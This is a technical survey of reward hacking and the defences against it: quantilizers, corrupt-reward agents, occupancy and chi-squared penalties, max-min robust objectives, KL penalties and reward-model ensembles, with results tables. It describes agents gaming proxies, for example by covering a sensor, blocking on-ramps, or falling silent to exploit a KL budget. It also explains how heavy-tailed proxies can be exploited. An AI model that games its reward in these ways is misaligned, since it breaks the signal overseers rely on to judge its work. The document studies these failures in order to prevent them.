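| 1 | 0.1% | 49.9% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Moderate optimisation removes the lazy option and helps a great deal. Past that point, further optimisation only makes the false reading more likely. The best q here is 0.5, but the agent can't identify this value from the observed reward, which keeps rising as q falls.

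Taylor's guarantee covers harms that the utility function leaves out, even if nobody knows what they are or which actions cause them. Suppose each action a does some unknown amount of harm c(a), which is zero or more. The quantilizer never raises an action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of acting from the base distribution. For example, if people acting normally have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

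No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a rule gave some action a probability above p(a)/q, a cost that fell on that action alone would break the guarantee. Within that limit, a rule maximises expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions their full p(a)/q first. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) contrasts this with plain optimisation, which has no such guarantee. Imitation has the strictest guarantee but does not improve on the base distribution.

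The assumption that costs are never negative matters because ordinary actions may have large harmful and beneficial side effects that roughly cancel out over the whole base distribution. Suppose that people's actions cause, on average, 10 units of unmeasured harm and 10 units of unmeasured benefit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then cause an expected harm of up to 1,000 units, with no guarantee of keeping any of the benefit. MIRI lists this among the design's weaknesses, along with its strong dependence on the choice of base distribution.

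An agent that aims for "good enough" might build a maximiser to do the job for it. A quantilizer avoids this to the extent that building a maximiser is rare in its base distribution.

Designers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many actions from the base distribution, scoring them and picking at random from the top fraction q. This is practical for q = 0.01, which needs perhaps a few hundred draws. It would be hopeless for a task that people would accomplish by chance only once in a billion attempts.

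### Many choices in a row

The guarantee weakens when the agent makes a series of choices and quantilises each one separately. The probability of a particular sequence of T actions can then rise by a factor of (1/q)ᵀ. With q = 0.01 and three steps, that factor is a million. If workers would accidentally carry out a harmful three-step sequence, such as a multi-step reward hack, once in a million attempts, the bound on the agent's risk is 1, which gives no protection.

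Taylor gives an example in which every choice is normal. An AI system buys or sells one share each minute, and the base distribution gives each action a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. A quantilizer can at most double the probability of any single trade. But over a million trades, it can write any million-bit program, including a dangerous AI system.

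If the harm of a series is the sum of the harms of its steps, the factor stays at 1/q, but the total risk still grows with the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, a quantilizer with a one-in-10,000 risk at each step would cause about one disaster on average, compared with about 0.01 for the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for repeated decisions under an independence assumption of this kind, and includes an algorithm that is not fundamentally slower than ordinary optimisation. The share-trading example violates such an assumption because no single trade is harmful.

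The alternative is to quantilise whole plans, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once. Taylor compares the two methods on a pair of games in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. With q = 0.125, quantilising each game separately requires both numbers to be at least 0.875, and can multiply the base distribution's cost by 64. Quantilising the pair together only requires the numbers to add up to at least 1.5, and the factor is 8. The joint method is safer because it optimises less. Over a long run, the improvement that a separate quantilizer gets at every step has to be spread across all the agent's choices.

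### Quantilising a corrupt reward

Everitt and colleagues adapt the idea to their own model. Their agent explores until it has seen every state, then picks at random from the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there. Each of these states is equally likely to be picked, so the base distribution is uniform.

Suppose that k of N states are corrupt and that all k are in the pool with a true reward of 0. Because high rewards are plentiful, the pool contains at least (1 − δ)N states. The agent's chance of picking a sound one is then at least 1 − k/((1 − δ)N), and a sound state is worth at least δ. A high threshold makes the sound states more valuable, but it shrinks the pool and so makes the corrupt ones more likely. The best balance is δ = 1 − √(k/N), and the average regret is then at most

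1 − (1 − √(k/N))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound on regret is about 0.06. In the earlier case, where two states in a hundred were corrupt, it is about 0.26, compared with a regret of 0.99 for the agent that maximised expected true reward. The protection weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common, and with one corrupt state in four the bound is 0.75.

Random actions alone do not protect an agent from corrupt rewards. Some standard RL methods add them so that the agent explores. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to an honest state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. Random actions almost always lead to the corrupt state, so these methods spend nearly all their time there. The quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states rather than among the actions, so it goes to each state half of the time.

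In most tasks, an agent cannot collect a high reward by staying in one state. It must instead sample among policies that draw their rewards from different states, because sampling gives no protection if every policy relies on the same broken sensor. The general version does this, but it has to evaluate every policy, and its inventors call it unsuitable for practical use. Its bound is also weak when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

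Their experiments use a small grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Goal tiles truly pay 0.9 and empty tiles pay 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps and recorded its average true reward:

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
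| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there, earning an observed reward of about 0.92. Softmax Q-learning, which favours better-looking actions but sometimes chooses others, also spent most of its time there. The quantilising agent's observed reward was similar to Q-learning's, but its true reward was usually far higher. That true reward varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

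The results with one goal tile are harder to interpret. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles, so an agent choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile should earn about 0.45. The agent earned less than this at every threshold, and at δ = 0.8 it almost always ended on the corrupt tile. With two and four goal tiles, the same reasoning predicts 0.60 and 0.72, close to most of the results. The experiment therefore supports the method where good options outnumber corrupt ones, in a world simple enough for the agent to visit every state.

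In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilizer that gave up around 20 per cent of its observed score could therefore choose from a large range of winning policies. They also suggest that seizing control of the reward channel may take a deliberate series of actions that few policies contain, in which case a quantilizer would be less likely to do it.

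### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Another form of restraint keeps the agent's choice deterministic but lowers its reward estimates for options it is unsure about. The obvious rule subtracts a fixed multiple of the uncertainty from each estimate and picks the option with the highest result. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* that this rule can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best available policy.

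In their problem, an agent must choose one of n boxes, whose hidden rewards are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The agent sees an estimate of each box's reward with normally distributed error, and it knows the standard deviation σ of that error. An agent that knew the reward distribution would calculate each box's expected reward given its estimate and choose the box with the highest. This agent is the ordinary maximiser with correct beliefs, and its choice is optimal here. The paper asks how an agent should choose when it doesn't know the distribution.

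Picking the highest estimate is a poor answer when some boxes are much noisier than others. A few boxes with enormous errors will usually produce the highest estimate, and the agent will end up with a box of ordinary value. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, since the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most. Earlier work had therefore suggested choosing the box with the highest value of

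estimate − c × σ

for some positive number c. But no single c suits every level of noise. Suppose that twenty boxes have a σ of 1,000 and that c is 1. Each of them has about a 16 per cent chance of an error more than one standard deviation above zero, so there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will do so, and it will then usually win by a wide margin. Raising c to 10 all but eliminates this risk. However, a box with a σ of 1 and a true reward of 7 then scores about −3 and loses to a noise-free box worth 1.

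Azizzadenesheli and colleagues put both traps in one set of boxes, so every c fails with high probability, even one chosen after seeing the estimates. The result holds for well-behaved distributions of rewards. For the exponential distribution, the optimal policy's advantage grows without limit, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of boxes. This growth is slow, so a designer with a few hundred options of similar uncertainty may never notice the problem.

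One proposal is to exclude noisy boxes instead of discounting them. The rule draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the boxes, starting with the least noisy, and picks the one with the highest estimate. It requires only a ranking of the boxes by noise. If a share s of the boxes has low enough noise, the rule earns on average at least s²/20 of what someone who could see inside every box would earn. When s is one half, this is only 1/80, but it does not shrink as the number of boxes grows. If too few boxes have low noise, even an agent that knows the distribution cannot guarantee any fixed fraction.

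The errors in this problem average out to zero and have a known spread, but the errors in a corrupt reward may have neither property. The fixed penalty therefore fails even in an easier setting than the one designers of partly trusted rewards face.

### When restraint pays

Wrong beliefs do more harm when the agent cannot undo its mistakes. Suppose that, in a run of 100 steps, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.7 and a novel one gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. If the novel action gives 1, an agent that tries it first gains 30 over the run compared with repeating the familiar action. If it gives 0, the agent loses 0.7 if it can go back and 70 if it is stuck. On average, trying the novel action is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 2 per cent when the agent can go back, or above 70 per cent when it cannot.

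An overconfident agent that puts the chance of success at 92 per cent will try the action whether or not it can go back. If the real chance is only 50 per cent, it still gains about 15 on average when it can go back, but loses 20 when it cannot. Restraint would therefore be better only when it cannot go back. However, being able to go back helps only if the agent notices the failure. The boat could have left the lagoon at any time, but nothing in its observed reward indicated that it was failing.

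Quantilizers also need the base distribution to rarely produce corrupt actions that score well. In the sensor example, workers cover the sensor once in a thousand attempts, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so once in a hundred. If the workers covered it 20 per cent of the time, the same quantilizer would do so every time, and its true reward would fall from 0.69 to 0, which is worse than imitating the workers.

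This makes q hard to set. It must be well above the rate of reward gaming in the base distribution, but small enough to improve on ordinary behaviour. If designers could measure that rate reliably, they would probably know enough about the false rewards to correct some of them directly.

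## How can partial trust in a proxy be written into a training objective?

To set q well, the designer of a quantilizer has to know how often ordinary behaviour games the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from how closely the proxy tracks the true reward during ordinary behaviour, and use that to work out how strongly to discourage the agent from behaving differently.

### Agreement on familiar ground

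They take a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and record how often it visits each combination of state and action. The result is a probability distribution called the policy's occupancy measure, which discounts later steps. Any policy's average reward is the reward function averaged over that policy's occupancy measure.

A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation coefficient over the reference policy's occupancy measure is r, where r is greater than zero. At r = 1 the two rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, and near 0 the proxy is almost no guide to the true reward. Situations that the reference policy rarely visits have little effect on r, and situations it never visits have none.

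An observed reward can therefore correlate highly with the true reward and still contain a serious error. In the sensor example, each of the three plans can be treated as a single action, with the human workers' behaviour as the reference policy. The workers cover the sensor once in a thousand attempts. The correlation between observed and true reward is then 0.992, even though the observed reward for covering the sensor is completely wrong.

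### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

An agent that optimises a proxy tends to move into situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. In the traffic simulator, optimising average speed led the autonomous cars to block the highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently, so this behaviour barely affected the correlation that made speed look like a sensible proxy.

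Laidlaw and colleagues measure the agent's departure by the chi-squared divergence between its occupancy measure and the reference policy's. Let L be the ratio of the two for a given state and action, so that L = 100 means the agent goes there 100 times as often. Then

χ² = the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's visits

If the agent behaves exactly like the reference policy, χ² is 0. It is 1 if the agent spends all its time in situations that make up half of the reference policy's visits, and 999 if they make up only a thousandth. The training objective is

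maximise (average proxy reward) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The weight λ (lambda) is 0 when r = 1, about 0.44σ when r = 0.9 and about 0.87σ when r = 0.5. The objective comes from a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If the bound is above zero, the agent does better than the reference policy and so has not hacked the reward, in the sense in which Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking.

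The penalty applies to both the situations the agent reaches and the actions it takes in them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising differences in actions alone cannot, in general, give a lower bound of this kind. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' visits apart, then estimate L from its output, because occupancy measures are hard to calculate directly. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

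They tested it in five environments, including the traffic simulator:

- In a simulated pandemic, the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In the diabetes simulation, the proxy reflects the cost of insulin instead of the patient's health.
- In chatbot training, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one plays the part of the true reward.
- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

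The table gives median true rewards. The KL penalty, which is standard in chatbot training, depends on the logarithm of how many times more often the agent takes an action than the reference policy does.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
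| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the reward in all five environments. With the χ² penalty, it avoided hacking and outperformed the reference policy in every environment. Its improvement was about 11 per cent of what training on the true reward achieved in the pandemic task and 86 per cent in the glucose task. In the tomato world, the penalised agent did better than the one trained on the true reward. For the chatbot, each response counts as one action, so penalising occupancy is equivalent to penalising actions, and the small gain over KL comes from using χ².

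These figures make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the weight that way.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same definition of a proxy but derive the objective from an explicit worst case. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers a set of world-models. Here the uncertainty set contains every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy over the reference policy's visits. The agent looks for the policy whose average reward is highest under the least favourable of these functions:

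choose π to maximise min J(π, R), with the minimum taken over all R in the uncertainty set

where J(π, R) is the average reward of policy π under reward function R.

Liu and colleagues solve the inner minimisation with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, and then confirm the answer with a shorter geometric argument. In that argument, they first rescale the proxy and all the candidate rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's visits. They then treat each function as an arrow whose squared length is the average of its square over those visits.

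1. The policy's average reward under R equals the average of L × R over the reference policy's visits. Because R averages 0 there, this is the same as the average of (L − 1) × R.
2. Every candidate R has length 1 and correlation r with the proxy. It therefore consists of r times the proxy, plus a remainder of length √(1 − r²) that is uncorrelated with the proxy and can otherwise point anywhere.
3. The departure L − 1 has length √χ². Its component along the proxy is the policy's average proxy reward, E[proxy]. By Pythagoras, the rest of the departure has length √(χ² − E[proxy]²).
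4. In the worst case, the remainder of R points directly against the rest of the departure.

Adding up the contributions gives the lower bound:

true improvement ≥ r·E[proxy] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E[proxy]²)

The true improvement is the policy's average true reward minus the reference policy's, in standard deviations of the true reward. E[proxy] is the same difference for the proxy, in standard deviations of the proxy. As before, r is the correlation and χ² measures the departure from the reference policy.

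Suppose a policy has E[proxy] = 1, so it beats the reference policy by one standard deviation on the proxy. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 2, the bound is 0.90 − 0.44 × 1 = 0.46. The designer is guaranteed a little under half of the apparent improvement, whichever reward in the set is the true one.

With r = 0.5 and the same χ², the bound is 0.50 − 0.87 × 1 = −0.37. The policy may still be an improvement, but it is worse than the reference policy under some reward function consistent with the designer's assumptions. A designer who wants a guarantee should keep the reference policy or look for a policy that departs less from it.

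With r = 0.9 and χ² = 5, the bound is 0.90 − 0.44 × 2 = 0.03. The proxy is as trustworthy as in the first case and its average is just as high, but the agent's policy is further from the reference policy, so almost none of the improvement is guaranteed. If two policies have equal proxy rewards, the designer should therefore prefer the one closer to the reference policy.

For any policy with a positive E[proxy], the bound is above zero only when

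χ² < E[proxy]² / (1 − r²)

At E[proxy] = 1, this limit is about 5.3 for r = 0.9 and 1.3 for r = 0.5. ORPO's lower bound is positive under the same condition, so the two bounds certify the same policies. The max-min bound is the exact worst case, so it is never lower than ORPO's and can rank policies differently.

In the sensor example, always preparing properly gives E[proxy] ≈ 1.00 and χ² ≈ 1.00, and the bound is 0.98. Always covering the sensor raises E[proxy] to 2.19, but it also raises χ² to 999 and lowers the bound to −1.80. Ordinary RL would cover the sensor, while the max-min agent prepares properly.

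### More distrust means more imitation

The worst case has an exact formula, so training does not have to simulate an adversary. Once this formula is divided by r, the agent maximises the proxy minus a weighted penalty for leaving the reference policy. The penalty's weight is √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 at r = 0.9, 1.7 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.1.

The penalty applies only to the part of the departure that does not follow the proxy. An agent would incur no penalty if it visited situations more often in exact proportion to how far their proxy reward is above average. In most environments it cannot do this precisely, because reaching one situation means passing through others. For a given departure, E[proxy] can be at most √χ². To have a positive bound, a policy must achieve at least 44 per cent of that maximum when r = 0.9, 87 per cent when r = 0.5 and 99.5 per cent when r = 0.1. If no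 policy can, the best choice is the reference policy, whose bound is 0. So if the designer greatly distrusts the proxy, the agent copies the reference policy and performs only as well as that policy does.

The guarantee also excludes policies that go where the reference policy never does, because no data constrain the true reward there and the worst case has no lower limit. If the workers in the sensor example never covered the sensor, r would be 1 and the weight on the penalty would be 0, but χ² for covering the sensor, the one action that matters, would be infinite. The penalty for that action would then be zero times infinity, which is undefined.

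The discriminator has to detect unfamiliar situations and assign them a very large L. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original discriminator had too little training to do this well. In the traffic simulator, the ORPO agent spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in situations that the reference policy never visited, while the max-min agent spent none. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator flagged no such situations for any agent, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed rare events.

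### Results in the five environments

Liu and colleagues compared max-min training with ORPO in the same five environments. The worst cases in the table are in standard deviations relative to the reference policy and exclude situations that policy never visited.

| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
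| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training had the better worst case in all five environments, but ORPO earned more true reward in three of them. Liu and colleagues chose ORPO's setting by its true reward and max-min's by its worst case, which gave each method an advantage on the measure where it did well.

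Part of the difference comes from the discriminator. With a more thoroughly trained discriminator, ORPO's worst case improved to −13,500 in the traffic simulator and −8.8 in the glucose task, both still much worse than max-min's. In the tomato world it improved to −1.09, better than max-min's, although this version of ORPO spent about three times as long in situations the reference policy never visited.

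The reference policy scores 0 on the worst-case measure, and every trained policy in the table scores below 0, so the theorem did not guarantee an improvement for any of them. Copying the reference policy would have scored higher on the quantity that max-min training is meant to maximise. Max-min training did raise the true reward above the reference policy's in all five environments, but that is an experimental finding about these particular rewards. The worst case of minus five million standard deviations mainly reflects how much more often the agent visited some situations than the reference policy did, and is not a plausible forecast.

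Liu and colleagues' Linear Max-Min variant excludes implausible rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Its worst-case results over such rewards were 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the true reward's own features, such as political cost, replaced or were added to those used in training. Narrowing the set of possible rewards therefore gives a stronger guarantee only if the designer has thought of the right features.

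### Guessing the correlation wrongly

The designer has to supply r, and usually cannot measure it without the true reward. If the guess is too high, the true reward may lie outside the uncertainty set, in which case the bound no longer holds. If it is too low, the agent should in theory only be too cautious, staying close to the reference policy.

The experiments do not fit that prediction. Liu and colleagues trained max-min agents at nine values of r in four of the environments. This table gives the true reward at five of those values:

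| r in training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.27 | −118.3 | 7.68 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 | 7.38 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 | 0.37 |

Across all nine values of r, the trained agent beat the reference policy in only 13 of 36 cases. At r = 0.1, where it should have been close to pure imitation, it did far worse than the reference policy in every environment. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low r to overly conservative training, but a merely conservative agent could have matched the reference policy by copying it.

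Another of their results suggests that the optimisation was failing. In the traffic simulator, they also calculated each policy's worst case at values of r other than the one used in training. At r = 0.9, the worst case was −9,330 for the policy trained at 0.9 and −22 for the policy trained at 0.3. If training had found the best policy for r = 0.9, no other policy could have beaten it there. Errors in the estimate of L are a likely cause, since they matter most when the penalty dominates the objective.

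Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r. A designer who can obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, perhaps from expert judgements, can estimate r with a confidence interval. The interval may be wide. With 100 independent cases and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. A cautious designer would use the lower end. Liu and colleagues also propose, but do not test, choosing the policy that loses least against the best policy for each possible r.

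### The KL penalty

Chatbot developers usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of χ²:

KL = the average of ln(π(a)/p(a)) over the agent's own actions

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and p(a) is the reference policy's probability for the same action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An agent that always does something the reference policy does once in a thousand attempts has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the reference policy never does it, the divergence is infinite.

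When the agent maximises its average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(reward/λ) and rescales them to add up to 1. In the sensor example, an agent with λ = 0.1 prepares properly about 96 per cent of the time and covers the sensor 4 per cent of the time. It covers the sensor 45 per cent of the time at λ = 0.05 and 98 per cent at λ = 0.03. As with a quantilizer, moderate optimisation helps, but the observed reward doesn't show when to stop lowering λ.

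### When the reference policy is only an imitation

A chatbot's reference policy is a language model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to such a model may not keep an agent close to the people the model imitates. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the model is uncertain of this and gives the action a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the model, but an infinite divergence from the person.

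They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which keeps a weighted collection of all computable models of the person. Their proof uses a twin, as Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem does. For every model of the person, the collection contains a twin that behaves identically until some event first happens, then pursues nearly maximal reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the twins keep a share of the total weight. If that share is a thousandth, the agent can wait for the event and then follow the twins' plan while diverging from the imitator by at most 6.9 nats in total, however long the plan lasts.

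The share is larger when a short program can describe the event and the goal. More training data help only by using up the simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent when the student replied positively. Each conversation was 256 tokens (pieces of text) long and had a fixed KL budget.

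With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral also gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used little more of it. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that Mixtral would do in only one of 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers behave this way even that often.

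GPT-3.5 Turbo, which served as the judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in about 85 per cent of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total KL budget lowered the average KL per token, but silence became no less common at 10 nats and more common at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

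The experiment supports only part of the theory. It does not test the claim that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run.

Their remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the person. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and any agent with a finite KL budget must avoid it. As long as the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, a policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person.

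The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that using several separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend this where errors could be catastrophic.

### When the reward has extreme errors

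In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) raise an objection that applies even if the reference policy is entirely trustworthy. They write the proxy as true utility plus an error and ask how often the error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

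Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t³. An agent could produce outputs that score above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases and otherwise copy the reference policy. This would raise its average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.15 nats. If it instead aimed for scores above a million in one case in 100,000, the gain would be at least as large and the divergence only about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the proxy exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

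In the heavy-tailed case, the agent behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. So if true utility is light-tailed, its average is no higher than under the reference policy, while the proxy grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and the gain in true utility can disappear without it. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies only when utility is ordinary, so selecting for ever higher proxy scores picks out outputs of ordinary utility with large errors.

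To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Scores for random text and for text written by a chatbot looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search every sequence, so more extreme scores may exist.

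The theorem implies only that the catastrophic policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. Capping the reward removes the problem but can introduce another. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

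### What changes with chi-squared

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for replacing KL with χ² because χ² rises much faster when an agent does something the reference policy rarely does. They note that Huang and co-authors also proposed χ² in 2024, mainly on theoretical grounds, for learning from human preferences.

This largely answers the objection about heavy tails. In the example with probabilities of 1/t³, √χ² now rises as the scores become more extreme, from about 316 when the agent aims for scores above 1,000 to about 10,000 when it aims for scores above a million. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that E[proxy] cannot exceed √χ², so a policy close to the reference policy cannot have a very high proxy reward. But this result holds only if the proxy has a finite standard deviation under the reference policy. If the proxy exceeded t with probability 1/t¹·⁵, its standard deviation would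 be infinite, and χ² could shrink towards zero while the average proxy reward stayed high.

A chi-squared penalty is less effective at addressing the gap between people and their imitators. Always doing something that the imitator does once in 22,000 attempts gives a √χ² of about 148, so the proxy reward must be much larger than under a KL penalty for the agent to choose this behaviour. But the penalty still measures distance from the imitator, and the bound only guarantees an improvement on the imitator's behaviour. If no person would take an action but the imitator gives it a small probability, the penalty discourages the action without ruling it out.

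## Does pessimism reduce reward hacking in language models?

A penalty for leaving the reference policy discourages all unusual behaviour, whether or not the reward for it is wrong. Developers can instead lower the reward wherever it looks doubtful. Researchers have tried this mainly with learned reward models.

### How search finds the overrated answers

A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give each response a score r such that

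P(response 2 preferred to response 1) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

A difference of 2 between the scores, for instance, means that the higher-scoring response should be preferred about 88 per cent of the time. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction.

Reward models make many errors. Those trained in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) predicted the preferred response in 60 to 75 per cent of held-out comparisons. Such errors do limited harm on ordinary responses. But training a chatbot to raise the score, or picking the highest-scoring of many responses, tends to favour the responses that the reward model overrates most. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls.

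Measuring true quality with human judges is expensive, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, and later scores the selected responses. According to Coste and colleagues, Gao's team found over-optimisation regardless of proxy size, although larger proxies and more data reduced it.

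Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one response in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than any correct response. The developer will then keep such a response in about 1 per cent of batches when N is 10, 10 per cent when N is 100 and 63 per cent when N is 1,000. Meanwhile, the benefit of having more sound responses to choose from grows more and more slowly. Accuracy therefore rises with N at first and then falls.

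The simplest way to limit optimisation is to keep N small in best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, which is also the limit for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Over-optimisation by best-of-N is a form of single-step reward hacking.

### Disagreement as a measure of doubt

An ensemble is a group of reward models that a developer trains for the same task from different random starting points. The more its members disagree about a response, the less a developer should trust the score. Coste and colleagues compare three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ that k models give a response:

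mean score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k

worst-case score = min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ)

penalised score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtract the standard deviation instead.

In this invented example, three reward models score three responses, and λ is 0.5:

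| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| B | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 6, 6, 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |

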